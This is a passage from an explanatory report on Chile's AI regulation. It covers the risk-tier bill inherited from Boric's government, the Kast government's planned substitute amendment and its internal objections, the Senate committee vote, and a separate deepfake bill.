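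The government's 2024 bill met several of these points, with much higher fines and a high-risk test that mentioned health. Canales's list of what an AI law should cover also included human-rights impact assessments, independent supervision and compensation. The bill may have become weaker on compensation if the Chamber did remove article 28, which let people sue for harm. She did agree with the business critics that data protection, digital skills and capable officials do more to determine AI's effects than the principles in a law.

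Some of the most serious risks come from the state. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026), a submission by the regional group Derechos Digitales, describes Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system that researchers studied as a pilot. It scores each child's risk of having their rights violated, and local childhood offices use the scores to decide which cases to handle first. The training data included records from the child-protection service and the education ministry. Derechos Digitales lists privacy, data protection and access to information among the rights affected.

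The same submission gives an example from Brazil in which courts were the only remedy. During the pandemic, software selected the recipients of emergency payments without human supervision. The programme reached 67.8 million people quickly, but those it left out had no administrative appeal and had to go to court.

Alerta Niñez would probably count as high-risk under the Chilean bill, because the Constitution protects children's privacy. Amunátegui and colleagues would go further and require an audit before the state used such a system to allocate help, since they think the state is harder to hold responsible than a company. For now, public bodies have guidance on disclosing the automated systems they use, which the Transparency Council, by then under González's presidency, published in July 2025 (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *Consejo para la Transparencia lanza guía para fortalecer la transparencia*,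 2025).

A University of Chile thesis, *Inteligencia artificial biométrica en Chile* (2025), argues that neither Chile's data protection rules nor the AI bill protects people adequately from biometric systems. For example, the 2024 bill's exception for live face recognition dropped the motion's requirement of a court order. Restoring that requirement would add no paperwork for start-ups.

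## The Senate and the Kast government's plan to replace the text

The bill spent about a year in the Senate's Future Challenges Committee before the senators voted on it. Chile changed presidents during that time, and the new government promised a replacement text. The government had not filed one when the committee stopped waiting and approved the inherited bill in general.

### A slow start in committee

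Boric's government pressed for the bill until the end of its term. It withdrew and reattached the bill's urgency label on 20 January 2026, less than two months before leaving office, according to *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 01 al 12 de junio* (2026), a list of pending bills from the National Chamber of Commerce (CNC). The science ministry also gave the bill its own chapter in its handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*.

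In mid-June the January entry was still the latest on the bill's list of movements. The urgency label had expired in February, before Kast took office, and his government had apparently not attached another, so the senators had no deadline for acting on the AI bill. The government was using urgency labels for other bills. On 9 June, for example, the Senate received its request for "simple" urgency on a bill about hourly work contracts.

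The committee took up the bill again on 15 June and invited a former science minister, most likely Aisén Etcheverry, who had presented the government's bill in 2024. The senators agreed to continue at a later session, according to CNC's *Movimientos de proyectos relevantes*, which gives no date for it.

In early July the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, joined representatives of more than 100 countries at a United Nations forum in Geneva on governing AI. By 30 August she planned to replace the bill's entire text through a total substitute amendment, which T13 reported the government would file "in the coming days".

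### How a substitute amendment works

The government would send the Senate a complete new text, and the senators would decide whether to replace the Chamber's 18 articles with it. If they agreed, the bill would keep its place in the second chamber and then return to the deputies, who could not write their own amendments.

A substitute amendment avoids two problems that a new bill would create. A new bill would have to start from the beginning, and the government's 2024 bill took 17 months to get through the Chamber, while Kast has a single four-year term. A new bill would also leave the old one pending, so the senators could still pass it.

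The disadvantage is that the Senate would write most of the law. The deputies heard dozens of speakers on the text they passed, but they would get back a very different bill, with no chance to review it article by article and change the parts they disliked.

Article 69 of the Constitution also requires an amendment to relate directly to the bill's main ideas. The committee's chair decides whether it does, and the committee can overrule the chair. Removing the risk tiers would probably be allowed, because the new text would still be a law on AI systems. A tax break for technology companies is more doubtful, though its defenders could point to article 1 of the bill, which says the state will promote the development of AI.

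In June, the Senate was already considering a government substitute amendment to a bill on workers' right to nursery care. The bill's committee heard the ministers of education, labour and women's affairs, then outside institutions and the government's budget office. It also asked the full Senate for a new deadline for amendments. A replacement AI law could need similar hearings, so using a substitute amendment may save less time than it seems to.

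### From preventing risks to attracting investment

Lincolao calls the inherited bill "incongruent" and objects that it follows European legislation centred on preventing risks and banning uses, T13 reported. Her replacement bill would draw on the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which in the government's view encourage investment and innovation.

The minister gave more detail in October. In *Ximena Lincolao*, an interview for the newspaper La Tercera, Gómez (2026) reports that the new text would be a flexible framework law, which sets general rules and leaves much of the detail for later. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reports that it would have no risk categories. The minister called a country that only watches "a passenger" and said she wanted to allow development, creation, testing and experimentation at every level.

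She has a good point about testing, given how broadly the Chamber defined "use". But Congress could solve this without removing the tiers, by narrowing the definition and restoring the research exemption from the 2024 bill.

The two foreign models are also less alike than the government's description implies. When the Chamber passed its bill in 2025, neither country had a general AI law. Singapore relied mostly on voluntary guidance and testing tools. In the United States, states and cities had started writing their own rules, some of them strict. New York City began requiring yearly bias audits of hiring software in 2023. If the Santiago firm sold its hiring program there, it could face a more specific duty than any in the Chilean bill. A law "like the United States" could therefore impose almost no duties, or quite demanding ones for particular uses.

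Experts warned about this in September, telling La Tercera that the challenge is to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). They accept that there is bureaucracy to cut, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as a defence of the old text.

The inherited bill sets stricter limits and heavier duties in areas including employment, education, health and public order, according to the Senate summary in CNN Chile. In the case of the rejected job applicant, the firm would therefore probably have to manage the risk of bias before selling its program. If the government deletes the risk categories without replacing them, that duty disappears.

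The applicant could still use the law against discrimination and the new data protection law, which is due to take effect in December 2026 and lets people object to important decisions that a machine makes about them. That right is weaker if a manager at the supermarket chain looks at the ranking and makes the final choice. Under either law, she would usually first have to suspect that something had gone wrong.

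A law without tiers could still protect her if Congress required anyone selling hiring software to test it for bias and keep the results. Lincolao says the choice between innovation and safety is a false dilemma. If she is right, the government should be able to name the safeguards it would keep, but its public statements have mostly covered what it wants to allow.

The minister has been more open about jobs. She accepts that AI will increase unemployment and is counting on training to limit the damage, Gómez reported. López (2026) reports in *Ministra Lincolao* that training is central to her case for treating AI as an opportunity. She also wants a less fearful debate, because "fear paralyses". But training programmes do not require a different model of regulation, and the previous government had already added education about AI to its own bill in August 2025.

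In *Ley de IA en Chile*, an opinion column published on 3 November, Gandolfi (2026) objected to treating the dispute as a contest between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it. He asked which model would protect people while helping Chile develop its own AI capacity. The inherited bill is weak on developing capacity, since it offers companies little beyond sandboxes and some training. The government has yet to show how its replacement would protect people.

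### The visit to Washington

Three weeks after the government promised to deliver its text within days, it was still preparing the amendment, and Lincolao was in Washington with members of Congress. *Con visitas a la NASA y a la Casa Blanca* (Corvalán, 2026) reports that the programme included NASA and the White House. The delegation wanted to learn from other countries' experience with technical standards, governance and the use of AI, and the legislators were comparing their own bills with foreign models.

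An earlier version of the story, *Ministra Lincolao y parlamentarios buscan argumentos en Washington* (Corvalán, 2026), described the visitors as looking for arguments. That seems about right, because the government had chosen the American approach before the trip. Taking legislators along also made political sense, because the amendment needs a majority in the Senate and then in the Chamber of Deputies, and neither chamber had seen a text.

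### Why the amendment was late

By early November the minister's draft was in trouble inside the government. It had drawn technical, legal and fiscal objections from three places, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026):

- the Ministry of the Presidency (Segpres), which manages the government's business in Congress
- the President's advisers, known as the "Second Floor" after their offices in the presidential palace
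- the Finance Ministry

These objections probably explain most of the delay. A science minister cannot file an amendment alone, because it goes to Congress in the President's name. A proposal that affects public money also normally needs a cost estimate from the Finance Ministry's budget office.

The most specific objection concerned 100% accelerated depreciation for technology firms. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit over several years, but the draft would let technology firms deduct all of it at once.

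A company that spends 600 million pesos on servers that last six years would ordinarily deduct 100 million a year, which saves it 27 million a year in tax at a rate of 27%. With 100% depreciation, it saves 162 million in the first year and nothing in the next five. The total is the same, but the state collects the tax later. If many companies build data centres at the same time, the loss of revenue in the first years could be large, and it would fall on the government that granted the tax break.

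There are respectable arguments for the measure. Earlier tax savings make an investment more attractive, and a country that wants data centres has to compete for them. The United States restored 100% depreciation for most business equipment in 2025, and Chile allowed it temporarily during the pandemic.

It is a poor way to help start-ups, though. A young software firm usually rents computing power, owns little equipment and may have no profit to deduct the cost from. Most of the benefit would go to large, profitable companies that buy a lot of hardware, and some of them would have invested in Chile anyway. The Finance Ministry was right to ask what the state would get in return.

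The tax break could also face a procedural objection in Congress. Article 65 of the Constitution requires tax laws to start in the Chamber of Deputies. The AI bill did start there, but this provision would first appear in the Senate. The finance minister has already had a similar problem with copyright. In July he promised a third version of the article on AI and intellectual property in his economic reform, and members of the Senate's Finance Committee doubted that the article belonged in the reform, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026).

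### The committee votes on the old text

The committee delayed its vote to consider the government's amendment. When none arrived, it unanimously approved the inherited bill, reportedly on 26 October 2026. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, whose other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón.

Edwards, Cruz-Coke and Ossandón come from the political right, and Cicardini and Celis from the centre-left. The three senators on the right chose to move ahead without the government's text, though a conservative government might have expected them to wait for it. Their votes do not necessarily mean they support the risk tiers, since a senator can vote for a bill in general and still want to rewrite every article. The three are a majority of the committee and could still adopt the government's replacement.

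The vote made the bill ready for the full Senate. If the Senate also approves it in general, the committee will take up the amendments, including any substitute text from the government. If the Senate rejects it, the bill goes to a mixed committee. The government therefore lost little by missing the vote, except some control over the timing. If it submitted no text of its own, the senators would work from the Chamber's articles.

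CNN Chile reported a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments and said the science ministry should present its proposal by then too. Such dates can easily change, as happened with the nursery bill in June.

As of 4 November 2026, the latest date for which the status is confirmed, the full Senate had not voted and the government's text was still a draft. The proposed deadline has since passed, but it is unconfirmed whether the Senate kept to it or the government met it.

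### The separate bill on digital imitations

Chilean news reports also describe another bill, Bulletin 17.795-19, as a law on AI. It deals with deepfakes, realistic imitations of a person's face, body or voice. The Chamber approved it in general in July 2026 with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). A 2026 report that "the deputies approved the AI bill" is probably about this one, since the general AI bill left the Chamber in October 2025.

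The deepfake bill would give everyone an exclusive right, called "digital integrity", to control realistic AI imitations of themselves. Anyone making one would need the person's prior consent, which could later be withdrawn, according to a report by the broadcaster TVR on the Chamber's Science Committee approving the bill. Digital platforms would have duties, and victims could seek remedies from the courts and the authorities. The right would continue after death. Heirs could act against an unauthorised recreation of a dead relative, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026).

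Both bills cover fake videos but treat them differently. If an advertising agency cloned a dead singer's voice for a commercial, the general AI bill would require it to label the recording as artificial. The deepfake bill would let the singer's heirs take action even if the recording was clearly labeled. Requiring consent gives stronger protection, but the rule needs a good exception for satire. Otherwise, a politician could block a parody that nobody would mistake for the truth.

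The deepfake bill would also leave a gap if the government's replacement dropped the labelling duty. An AI-generated photograph of a flooded street in Valparaíso could cause panic, but a consent requirement would not cover it because the image imitates nobody.
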